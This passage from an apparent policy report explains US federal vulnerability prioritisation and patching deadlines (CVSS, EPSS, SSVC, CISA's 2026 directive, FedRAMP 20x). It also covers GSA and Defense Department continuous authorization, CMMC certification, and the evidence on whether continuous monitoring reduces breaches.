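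If they can repair 500, the choice depends on the cost of missing an exploited flaw. Rule A catches five more exploited flaws but requires 440 more repairs, or 88 for each extra flaw caught. At $500 a repair, that is worthwhile only if an exploited flaw costs the company more than $44,000 on average. A hospital's average loss might easily exceed that figure, while a small shop's might not.

However, a team with time for 500 repairs could do better than either rule by finishing rule B's list and then picking 440 of the remaining 940 flaws at random. It would expect to fix about seven of the 15 exploited flaws that rule B missed, for a total of about 42. Adding even random repairs to a narrow rule can fix more exploited flaws than using a wider rule, so a team with spare capacity should keep working down the ranking past the cut-off.

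The real methods produce a similar contrast. FIRST tested CVSS and EPSS on about 139,000 vulnerabilities by comparing their scores on 1 October 2023 with the attacks that its data partners detected over the next 30 days. Attackers exploited roughly 3,900 of the vulnerabilities during that period.

| Rule | Share of all flaws flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
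| EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

For every 1,000 flaws, the CVSS rule required 574 repairs, which included 23 of the 28 flaws that attackers exploited. The EPSS rule required 27 repairs, which included about 17 of the exploited flaws. Each additional exploited flaw repaired under the CVSS rule therefore took about a hundred more repairs.

FIRST tested its own model against the same kind of sensor data that had trained it, although it publishes both scores and so had no obvious reason to favour either. The test counts any exploitation the sensors missed as no exploitation, which probably makes the recall of both rules look better than it is. A single company's results could also differ a great deal, because it runs only some of the affected products and attackers may have particular reasons to target it.

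### One number for a whole organisation

Senior officials usually want a single figure for an agency. ExecutiveGov reported that Homeland Security planned to create one through the CDM program. Jeanette Manfra, then an assistant secretary at the department, wanted a simple score that would help agencies understand where they stood and demonstrate progress. The department introduced the Agency-Wide Adaptive Risk Enumeration (AWARE), which gives open vulnerabilities points based on severity and raises the points as the vulnerabilities age, so an agency can lower its score by patching the worst flaws quickly. Averaging the points over an agency's machines, as iPost did for its sites, can hide a few machines with very high scores.

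Suppose two agencies each have 1,000 machines, with an average of 10 points per machine. In the first, every machine has 10 points. In the second, 990 machines have none and ten have 1,000 each. The first agency needs better routine patching, while the second has ten machines that someone should look at today.

An agency can also improve its average by growing. If it buys 1,000 new laptops with no findings, its average falls from 10 to 5 even though nobody has repaired anything. The total would stay at 10,000, but totals make large agencies look bad. An official who saw the average alongside the total, the ten worst machines and the number of overdue repairs would be harder to mislead.

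The Army Research Laboratory wanted a system's risk score to rise or fall with the threat or the needs of a mission, according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. For example, commanders might triple the points of a supply server during an operation that depended on it, then return them to normal afterwards. This method accounts for the machine's importance, which iPost did not, but somebody has to keep the list of important machines up to date.

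The laboratory's first attempt, in 2012, was based on the State Department's source code. Its database stored every scan result and alert as a separate event and kept no lasting record for each machine. Staff could search for everything about one computer, but they could not attach a risk score to it, because the combined record existed only in the search results.

The next problem was the volume of data. The laboratory expected more than a terabyte a day, or about 12 megabytes a second. One system it tested took in less than one megabyte a second, while the system it adopted in 2014 averaged 50 megabytes a second.

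### Decisions instead of scores: SSVC

An administrator cannot tell when to act from a flaw's score or an agency's score. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to guide that decision. It replaces the score with a decision tree, a short series of questions whose answers lead to an action.

In June 2026 CISA used SSVC to set patching deadlines for civilian agencies. The tree in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* has four yes-or-no questions:

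- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the attack give them total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

These are the deadlines for each combination of answers:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
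|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic check |

Any flaw with at least three "yes" answers must be fixed within three days, and every other flaw in the catalogue within 14. The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker got in before the patch, which is necessary because patching does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Help Net Security reports that intruders in the Ivanti attacks could evade the company's own tool for checking a device, so a clean result did not rule out a break-in.

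Suppose the flaw in the invoice server's software is not in the catalogue, but attackers could automate the attack and take full control. An agency would have three days to fix it on a server that faces the internet and 60 days on one that doesn't, even though the basic CVSS score would be the same for both. An administrator who wrongly labels the exposed server as internal would give attackers 57 extra days. CISA partly guards against this error by requiring agencies to let it scan their networks from outside and to confirm every quarter which addresses and domain names are exposed.

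The tree also works only if every question has an answer. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive that set the deadlines, says that CISA publishes three of the four answers for every CVE. Garrity disputes this. On the day of the directive, he put the coverage at 45.8% of CVEs, which would leave agencies to judge more than half of them by hand. He has a commercial interest, since his company offers 90% coverage, but agencies can check the 45.8% figure against CISA's public data.

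Another weakness is that the tree is applied to one flaw at a time. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth*, also from a vendor, describes two flaws, one in an exposed web server and one in Windows inside the network. Under the table, an agency could put off fixing each of them, but together they let an attacker on the internet take control of the whole Windows network. CVSS and EPSS have the same weakness. Finding such combinations usually takes a penetration test or a map of which machines can reach which others.

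### How patching became a dated duty

Civilian agencies must follow the table because CISA issued it as a binding operational directive, an order that Homeland Security has the legal authority to give them. These directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

Earlier directives set deadlines mainly by severity. In 2015 Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. In 2019 CISA cut this to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for high-severity flaws. In 2021 it created the KEV catalogue and generally allowed two weeks to fix recent listed flaws and six months for older ones. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

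The 2026 directive combines and replaces the 2019 and 2021 orders. It gave agencies until 9 August to update their procedures and until 7 December to start meeting the full set of deadlines. By October, CISA was already giving many new catalogue entries three-day due dates, and due dates no longer followed severity. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) describes four flaws that all had to be fixed by 17 October, though one was of medium severity, one high and two critical. In the Ivanti case, CISA set different deadlines for two flaws in the same product: three days, with a forensic check, for one that raised an attacker's privileges, and 14 days for one that allowed file uploads.

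The directive also relaxed some deadlines. The 2019 rule gave agencies 30 days to fix a high-severity flaw on an exposed system. They now have 60 days if the flaw has no known exploitation, attackers cannot automate the attack, and it gives them only partial control. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell under the three-day rule, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* gives similar figures for federal agencies in general. CyberScoop's version is more specific, and data from one agency is weak evidence of the workload at a hundred others.

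### What AI changed in 2026

CISA gave AI as one reason for the shorter deadlines. The directive says that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and an attack. Chris Butera, the CISA official who presented the directive, told reporters more bluntly that defenders could not wait weeks to patch systems that AI could exploit by itself.

There is better evidence that AI is increasing the number of known flaws. GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) reports that FIRST forecast 59,000 CVEs for the year in February 2026 and had raised the forecast to about 66,000 by the middle of the year. The actual count passed the higher forecast by mid-September. ITPro gives a later forecast of 96,000 and attributes the growth to research done with AI. A consultant it quotes warns that AI also produces credible-looking reports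 that someone has to check, so the danger may not be growing as fast as the number of reports.

On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and others, and said it had responded to numerous incidents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the alert as saying that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but do not change which vulnerabilities they go after. If that is right, the methods for ranking flaws should still work fairly well, and AI mainly shortens the time available for repairs. CISA did not say how many incidents there had been, so it is hard to judge how well supported its conclusion is. Attackers' choice of vulnerabilities could also change. If AI makes it easy to attack flaws that were once too much trouble, a model like EPSS will score them too low until its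 developers retrain it on the new attacks.

### FedRAMP's deadlines for cloud services

FedRAMP sets separate deadlines for cloud companies that serve federal agencies. Under the rules it published in June 2026, a provider has to judge whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit each flaw, whether anything sent from the internet could reach it, and how much harm it could do to agencies. Lunato and Hughes explain that the scale of harm runs from N1, a minimal effect on customers, to N5, a debilitating effect on more than one agency.

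The deadlines also depend on the service's certification class, with Class D the most demanding. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) includes these limits:

| Harm | Class B: exploitable and reachable | Class C: exploitable and reachable | Class D: exploitable and reachable | Class D: exploitable, not reachable | Class D: not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
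| N4 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

FedRAMP had first proposed a simpler rule in 2025. Synack's *FedRAMP forges ahead with faster vulnerability remediation* reports that providers would have had three days to deal with any credibly exploitable flaw reachable from the internet, a tenth of the time the existing guidelines allowed. FedRAMP soon replaced this with deadlines based on how much harm a flaw could cause. For the most sensitive systems, InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP’s New Vulnerability Detection and Response Standard*, from September 2025, gives the same limits that apply to Class D today.

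CISA's directive therefore changed the starting date but not these numbers. FedRAMP had planned to make the rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. FedRAMP (2026) responded to the directive within a week by moving the date to 7 December 2026. Services that have not adopted the rules by 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

FedRAMP requires providers to adopt a process for finding and handling vulnerabilities, but says only that they "should" meet the deadlines in the table. Each deadline runs from when the provider has evaluated the vulnerability. A provider can meet the deadline without removing the vulnerability if it reduces the potential harm to a lower level on the scale.

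FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow its rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations, but the published limits are not obviously equivalent. If a flaw is exposed and automatable and gives total control, CISA allows three days to fix it, even if it is not in the catalogue. A Class B provider that rated the same flaw N3 would have 32 days. FedRAMP says the provider can quickly block the attack without patching, so that the flaw is no longer reachable or automatable and no longer needs an urgent patch. That is a reasonable way to reduce risk if the provider does it within three days, but FedRAMP's table does not require this.

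Much depends on the provider's own judgement, and a provider has an incentive to rate a flaw as unlikely to be exploited, since this can extend the deadline from 12 hours to eight days. To counter this, FedRAMP requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) also warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgement will count against a provider's certification. But agencies may not look closely at the ratings. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP recommended that agencies normally review only overdue or accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2, so they would not normally review a flaw that the provider had wrongly rated N2.

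The rules do fix one of iPost's problems by requiring providers to treat a failure in their own detection process as a vulnerability. If a scanner cannot reach a server, that failure is a finding with a severity and a deadline. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for a pilot of its newer certification route, applies the same principle to failed checks of other controls.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

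CISA chose three days partly because it thought agencies could manage it. AFCEA quotes Butera: "That is why we didn't choose, for example, a 24-hour deadline." CISA had discussed the timing with a few agencies beforehand, and Butera was confident they could meet the deadline despite deep cuts to their staff and budgets.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and he expected such deadlines to be frequent. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a note from the law firm Wiley, calls the deadline extremely aggressive and points out that it assumes a patch or other remedy already exists.

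Organisations usually take much longer than three days to fix flaws in the catalogue. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA's officials cited in support of the directive, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures are not specific to federal agencies, but they suggest many organisations would have to change how they work to meet the new limits.

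Better data would help CISA choose a deadline, but they could not choose it. Suppose an exposed flaw on the invoice server has a 1% chance each day of letting an intruder in. The chance of a break-in before the repair is then 1 − 0.99^*n* for a deadline of *n* days:

| Deadline | Chance of a break-in first |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% |
| 14 days | 13% |
| 60 days | 45% |

*Invented daily risk; the repair happens on the last permitted day.*

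The right deadline depends on costs as well as the probabilities in the table. Shortening the deadline from 14 days to three lowers the chance of a break-in by about ten percentage points. If meeting the shorter deadline costs $20,000 in overtime and lost sales while the server is down, it is worthwhile only if a break-in would cost more than about $200,000. Two companies with the same server and the same data could reasonably choose different deadlines if one could absorb that loss and the other would go bankrupt.

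The right deadline also depends on whose losses count. If thieves publish the invoices, the company's customers bear part of the harm. A finance director who considers only the company's costs will accept a longer deadline than the customers would, and customers are seldom asked. A regulator can impose a shorter deadline on their behalf, as CISA does for people whose records federal agencies hold, but CISA also has to decide how much disruption to government services a lower risk is worth.

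## How monitoring results decide whether a system may keep operating

A patching deadline matters more if a system can lose its permission to run for missing it. This seldom happened under the older federal procedure, because an official's approval lasted up to three years and little required the official to review monitoring results in between. Changing this took several rounds of policy, which agencies are still working out how to apply.

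### The policy changes of 2010 to 2016

NIST took the first step in February 2010 with Revision 1 of Special Publication 800-37, its guide to authorizing systems. The revision dropped the name "certification and accreditation" and described a six-step process ending with monitoring. The 2004 procedure also ended with monitoring, but the revision added that officials should use the results to keep deciding whether the risk was still acceptable.

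Special Publication 800-137 (Dempsey et al., September 2011) explains how to build a monitoring program. The same month, OMB said in its yearly reporting instructions that an agency could use such a program to satisfy the three-year requirement instead of doing a separate reauthorization.

In November 2013 OMB turned this permission into an instruction. Its memorandum M-14-03, *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems*, defines ongoing authorization as "the ongoing determination and acceptance of information security risk". Ongoing authorization was to replace reauthorization at a single point in time. Agencies had until the end of February 2014 to write a monitoring strategy, and the memorandum directed them to the CDM program for tools.

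Congress followed in December 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, sponsored by Carper, who had chaired the hearing where Streufert showed his binders. The Act required agencies to use automated tools in their testing and let Homeland Security issue binding directives, which CISA now uses to set patching deadlines. It also required OMB to remove wasteful reporting from Circular A-130. The Act added continuous checks but kept the yearly tests and the yearly independent evaluation of each agency.

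In 2016, OMB revised its circular to drop the fixed three-year limit. Agencies could then reauthorize a system on a schedule or after an event, depending on their risk tolerance. GSA (2026) still cites the 2014 Act and the circular as the basis of its security policy.

Homeland Security gained authority from these changes, and security staff no longer had to rewrite the same documentation every three years. The officials who sign authorizations had less to gain. They could turn to other work after signing a three-year authorization, but an open-ended one requires them to keep reading reports and, after a breach, to explain why they did not act on them.

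### Ongoing authorization at GSA

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the government's buildings and much of its purchasing and runs FedRAMP, has a formal program for authorizations without an end date. GSA set out the rules in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) Strategy & Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program* (2022), and its *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) shows that the program was still in force in August 2026.

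Suppose the invoice server belonged to GSA. It would have to meet four conditions before it could enter:

- Within the past 18 months, assessors have examined all the controls that its category requires, and an official has authorized it.
- It runs the monitoring tools that GSA prescribes for systems of its kind.
- It meets every control on a short list that GSA considers critical. (Until June 2026 GSA called these "showstoppers".)
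- It complies with CISA's directives.

The first condition requires ongoing authorization to start with a complete traditional assessment. The last condition gives CISA's deadlines some force they would otherwise lack, because a server that misses them may not qualify for ongoing authorization.

A GSA team then rates each item on a checklist green, yellow or red, covering the monitoring tools, vulnerabilities, settings, critical controls and documents. A yellow or red rating can delay the server or keep it out, but not automatically. If the results are good enough, the chief information security officer and the authorizing official sign a letter, and the server no longer needs reauthorization every three years.

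From then on, independent assessors review the server twice a year. They use set measures for hardware, software, settings, vulnerabilities and security events, and check that the server's staff have kept documents up to date. If a control failed at a random moment and the two officials learned of it only through these reviews, they would find out after an average of three months, compared with 18 months under a three-year cycle. GSA's tools should find the failure much sooner, but the scanner's weekly findings don't go to the people who decide whether the server may keep running.

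GSA lets the review team decide, case by case, whether a system's staff may fix problems and improve their results before the review is complete. The repairs are welcome, but they can make the review less informative, because officials may see the improved results rather than the system's condition for most of the previous six months. Reporting the results from before and after the repairs would solve this.

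If the officials decide that the server does not meet the requirements, they declare it non-compliant and put it on probation with a deadline for repairs. Staff who miss the deadline must explain their progress. The officials can then accept a plan for the remaining work or remove the server from the program. A removed server must go through the older, standard authorization procedure, but it does not necessarily go offline.

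A security breach or a significant change to the server or its surroundings may also trigger a new authorization. GSA's examples include moving a system to the cloud, receiving credible information that somebody is targeting the agency, and installing a new version of the operating system. Most servers get a new version every few years, so how often they need a new authorization depends largely on how strictly staff interpret "significant". The official can order a complete review or one limited to whatever the event affected.

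As under the old procedure, the authorizing official has to read the results and accept the risk, and no score renews or ends an authorization by itself. The monitoring program changes only how recent the evidence is and how often the official has to consider it.

### Continuous authorization in the Defense Department

Teams that release new software several times a day would never finish reauthorizing if each release could count as a significant change. In 2018, the Air Force began authorizing the process that Kessel Run, one of its software units, used to build and test its software. A release that passed the tests could then go into service without a new signature.

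In a February 2022 memorandum, the Defense Department set conditions for this arrangement, called continuous authorization to operate. A team has to monitor its controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved process with automated security tests. A team that controls its own software and has engineers to maintain the tests can meet these conditions much more easily than one running a twenty-year-old supply system whose manufacturer no longer exists.

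The *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains how an official can authorize a system without setting an end date. It was written by a working group at ATARC, a non-profit that brings together government and industry. The monitoring program has to keep supplying the information the official needs, preferably on a dashboard that the official can open at any time. People have to check any controls that software cannot. The official remains accountable for understanding and accepting the risk.

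In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a broader replacement for its risk management process. It has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles that include automation, critical controls and continuous monitoring. The department said its existing process relied too much on static checklists and manual work. But the announcement did not itself replace the detailed instruction that defence officials follow when they authorize a system.

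The services have made more modest changes in practice. A U.S. Army (2025) memorandum removed the service-wide deadline for systems to enter continuous monitoring and left the timing to authorizing officials and system owners. This may be sensible, since a system that is not ready could meet a deadline only on paper, but it also puts less pressure on owners who prefer the old routine to change. The memorandum reduced duplicate work right away by cutting several overlapping assessments of a system to one. It also lengthened the Army's list of critical controls from 52 to 58.

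### FedRAMP 20x and its indicators

FedRAMP has gone furthest in rebuilding an authorization process around monitoring data. It had a strong reason to, because its existing process was slow. At the start of fiscal 2025, services waited more than a year for a final authorization, and sometimes nearly two (FedRAMP, 2025). A little over 350 had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. FedRAMP published these figures while promoting its own replacement for that process, but the backlog was serious enough that OMB had ordered faster procedures in 2024.

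Providers also had to find an agency willing to sponsor them. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, said that many providers ran into this barrier because the first authorization was so much work for the agency. She hoped that a new process would attract start-ups that had put off selling to the government until they had more money.

FedRAMP announced its 20x process in March 2025. Providers can apply without a sponsor. They show how they perform against key security indicators instead of describing how they meet several hundred controls.

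FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, an introduction for providers, explains that a control defines a required protection, while an indicator provides measurable evidence that the protection works. Kundra had asked for something similar in 2009.

FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records that a preview of the final rules cut the indicators from 60 to 46. Ten of the 14 removed were procedural duties that FedRAMP moved into its ordinary rules, and merging similar indicators accounted for the rest. Providers must also follow more than 150 rules, so the indicator count understates the work involved.

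### One indicator and the control behind it

Many companies run a vulnerability disclosure program, which invites outsiders to report flaws in their products. FedRAMP's current list, *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has one indicator for these programs. That indicator corresponds to a single item in NIST's catalogue, so the two are easy to compare.

| | NIST control RA-5(11) | FedRAMP indicator KSI-PIY-RVD |
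|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "Establish a public reporting channel for receiving reports of vulnerabilities" | "The effectiveness of the provider's vulnerability disclosure program is persistently reviewed" |
| Possible evidence | A web page with an address for reports | The time taken to answer reports, and the share of genuine flaws repaired on time |
| How a provider could comply and still do badly | Nobody reads what arrives at the address | The provider sets itself an easy target |

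*The last two rows are illustrations, not FedRAMP's wording.*

The control is easy to check, but meeting it proves little. The indicator is a better test, but someone has to decide what "effective" means. One provider might aim to answer 90% of reports within two days, while another might allow a month. FedRAMP says it is intentionally vague about what providers should do because services differ so much. *Time for a Change*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that providers are largely expected to define and justify their own methods.

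This freedom lets a provider choose checks that fit its service, but it makes providers harder to compare. A 98% pass rate against a lenient target may be worse than 90% against a strict one. FedRAMP hopes competition will help, and tells providers they are competing to show agencies better measurements than everyone else. That will work only if agencies read the measurements closely enough to notice a lenient target.

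Most indicators cover far more than one control. FedRAMP links the indicator on giving users only the access they need to about 50 controls in NIST's catalogue, and a pass does not establish that all 50 are in place. It links the indicator on executive support to none. FedRAMP changed many of these links on 13 October 2026, less than four months after it launched the rules. For example, it linked the indicator on managing settings to a control about synchronising clocks. An agency that needs to know about a particular control should treat the links as a rough guide.

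### Persistent validation and what happens after a failure

Providers have to check their own performance against the indicators on a regular cycle, which FedRAMP calls persistent validation. FedRAMP's 2025 draft *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard* proposed that providers document the goal of each indicator, with clear criteria for passing and failing. For each indicator, they would also document the machines, accounts or people they would check, the checks that software and staff would each carry out, and how often.

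One indicator requires a provider to manage its settings with automation and review them persistently for drift. If the invoice company sold its software to agencies, it could use its existing check of storage folders for this indicator, and any folder that did not match the list would count as a failure.

In the pilots, FedRAMP required automated checks at least every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones. It required checks on things software could not test, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. By the half-interval rule, an exposed folder would go unnoticed for an average of three and a half days in a low-impact service and a day and a half in a moderate-impact one. A lapsed staff procedure would go unnoticed for an average of about six weeks.

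If the program finds that the invoices folder is public, the company has to treat this as a vulnerability. It has to judge how exploitable and harmful the vulnerability is, repair it under the same deadlines as a software flaw, and include it in its regular reports. If the program itself stops working, the company has to treat that as a vulnerability too.

A failed check does not suspend the service's certification. Automatic suspension would cut off agencies over minor faults, and it would encourage providers to write checks that never fail. People therefore still have to review the results and decide when failures are serious enough to matter. According to FedRAMP, formal reporting is moving from monthly submissions to a shared report every three months. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) reports that providers are also supposed to update their evidence automatically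 as things change. Officials who read this evidence regularly will be much better informed than before, but those who wait for the report will learn about problems later than under the monthly system.

### What the independent assessor checks

The provider normally hires an assessor from a list that FedRAMP recognises. The final rules, in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), divide the assessor's work into two parts. Verification confirms that the provider has done what it wrote down, for example that its firewall has rules for blocking traffic. Validation confirms that the measure works, for example that the firewall blocks that traffic. Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not just review documents or screenshots.

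Assessors also have to examine the provider's checking program. Under the pilot rules, FedRAMP required them to test whether the automated checks were effective and complete, and whether they covered every resource on the provider's list. GAO had asked the State Department for much the same assurance about iPost, and the department had refused to document it. Pilot assessors reported what they found on each indicator but could not recommend for or against authorization, which was FedRAMP's decision.

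FedRAMP's 2025 draft proposed limiting repeat assessments to the significant changes a provider had made since the last one. The final rules instead require an assessor to cover every indicator at least once a year. Keeping a conventional annual audit makes sense even in a program meant to move beyond such audits, because an assessor who looked only at recorded changes would tend to miss drift, which often goes unrecorded.

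The provider chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private certification schemes. FedRAMP also lets assessors advise a provider on improving its security measures and its checks, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. A good assessor's advice will often be useful, but the assessor may later have to judge work based on that advice.

### The pilots and the first certifications

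In the first pilot, for low-impact services, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, it reviewed only 13 of them, partly because demand was higher than expected and partly because of the government shutdown that autumn.

The second pilot tested moderate-impact services from November 2025 to March 2026. According to FedRAMP (2026), it drew 14 qualifying submissions. The first group of providers received authorizations on 6 March 2026, and six more had them by 27 April. The pilot was open to providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services that the government wanted quickly, and companies selling compliance tools. Those companies stood to gain from the new process, since other providers will need such tools to meet its requirements.

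FedRAMP concluded that its indicators adapt easily to higher levels of security and that providers can build the checks into their existing tools. Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply they should test. The pilots are good evidence that capable companies can produce this kind of data, but weaker evidence that the process will work for everyone, because the participants were self-selected and had unusual help. FedTech reports that the first three providers in the second pilot each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting anything. The pilots also did not test whether the new checks left services with fewer weaknesses than the old ones.

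FedRAMP launched its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026 and announced them the next day in *Propelling Change* (2026). The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. The older route, called Rev5 after the edition of NIST's catalogue it uses, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027. A provider that applies must supply evidence of its current status that it has checked within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026).

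The new rules also rename FedRAMP's "authorization" a "certification". *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the change is meant to prevent confusion with an agency's own authorization to operate. According to a preview of the rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency that wants to use a certified service must still authorize it and send FedRAMP the authorization letter. NIST dropped the word "certification" in 2010, and FedRAMP has revived it with much the same division of labour, in which one body examines the service and an official elsewhere accepts the risk.

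On 2 November, FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the level that replaced "moderate". It went to the AI company Perplexity about nine weeks after applications for that class opened. That is far quicker than the old waits of a year or more, but it is only one case. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* also counted seven certifications in Class A, a new entry level, but none yet under the final rules in Class B (formerly low) or Class D (formerly high). About 26 services held limited certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 products had begun the process.

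It is less clear how much agencies use the new evidence. In May, FedTech reported that most had never reviewed a 20x package and that many were unsure what to do with one. FedRAMP says that services from the pilots are already widely used across government, but FedScoop quotes it as admitting that it lacks the data to show this properly. The case for continuous evidence also depends on officials looking at the measurements after they authorize a service, and even good usage figures would not show whether they do.

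### Why dated certificates survive

Periodic certificates remain common even in the organisations that have done most to move beyond them. A provider can enter FedRAMP's Class A by submitting a SOC 2 Type II report, which is an accountant's opinion on how controls worked over a past period (FedRAMP, 2026). GSA accepts audit reports of this kind for minor cloud software. It also still requires a new authorization at least every three years for its own systems outside the ongoing program, and in some cases it grants authorizations for as little as 90 days.

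Dated certificates are becoming more common in defence contracting. Since 2017 the Defense Department had required contractors that hold sensitive information to follow a NIST list of 110 security requirements, but had largely taken their word that they did. In 2019 its Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to prove compliance before they can win work.

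CMMC has three levels. At Level 2, which covers the 110 requirements, some companies may assess themselves and others must hire an outside assessor. An assessment is valid for three years, and a senior person at the company must affirm every year that the company still complies. The department began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. Under its contracting rule, outside assessments were due to become a general condition of Level 2 contracts a year later.

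| Arrangement | Routine checks | Independent review | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA standard authorization | GSA's monitoring tools | A full assessment before each authorization | Up to three years |
| GSA ongoing authorization | GSA's monitoring tools | Twice a year | No end date, but officials can end it |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | Every three days for automated checks in the pilot | Yearly | No fixed term, but the provider must pass yearly reviews |
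| CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | Left largely to the company | Every three years | Three years, with yearly affirmations |

Contracts are one reason for the difference. A contracting officer with five bids has to know on a particular day which bidders are eligible. A certificate provides a yes-or-no result that a losing bidder can challenge. If a dashboard showed 94% on Monday and 91% on Thursday, the officer would have to decide what counts as a pass and defend that decision if a bidder sued.

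Continuous monitoring may be impractical for small firms. A machine shop with fifteen computers can have someone check them by hand every month and hire an assessor every three years. It probably has no engineer to maintain automated checks for each of its customers, and it may not want those customers to see its weaknesses. Even a CMMC certificate is expensive for such a firm, which is partly why the Defense Department cut the program from five levels to three in 2021, after complaints from industry. Large contractors can spread the cost over more work, and assessment firms gain business because the government requires certification.

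The three-year certificate still depends on monitoring between assessments. With the 1% monthly chance of drift assumed earlier, 12 or 13 of the 110 requirements would no longer be met by the first yearly affirmation if nobody checked and repaired them. The person who signs it would be making a false statement, perhaps unknowingly. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's loss.

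This liability gives companies a reason to check their controls, but it may also make them reluctant to share the results. Daily telemetry creates a dated record of every failure, which a prosecutor or a dissatisfied customer could use to argue that the firm knew it was not complying, whereas a firm with only a certificate can point to an assessor's signature. Buyers who want live data from their suppliers may therefore have to agree in the contract that a failure the supplier reports honestly and repairs on time is not in itself a breach.

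## Whether continuous monitoring prevents breaches, and how it fails

A supplier that shares live data takes on a legal risk, and its customers pay for the extra work. These burdens are worthwhile only if they lead to fewer breaches. Supporters of continuous monitoring make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that organisations repair weaknesses faster, that measured posture predicts who will suffer a breach, and that monitoring reduces breaches. The evidence is fairly good for prediction, mixed for repair times and thin for the effect on breaches.

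### Repair times for known-exploited flaws

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue of known-exploited flaws, was meant to "reduce cyber incidents". Researchers have mostly measured how quickly organisations repair the listed flaws, which is easier than measuring whether incidents fell.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a report for Bitsight, which sells security ratings, provides the widest comparison. Bitsight scanned the internet-facing machines of more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. The median repair time was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Severity accounts for part of the gap, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations still repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but there was almost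 no difference for medium-severity flaws. Publicity may account for some of the rest, since news of the attacks would have made some administrators hurry even without the listing.

The deadlines bind only federal agencies, so Edwards compared agencies with other organisations. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies repaired 54% on time and other organisations 34%. Across all deadlines, the gap averaged about 15 percentage points. This is decent evidence that a binding deadline changes behaviour, but the comparison has no figures from before the directive, when agencies may already have been faster. Edwards also found that large organisations repair flaws faster than small ones, and many agencies are large, so size may explain part of the gap.

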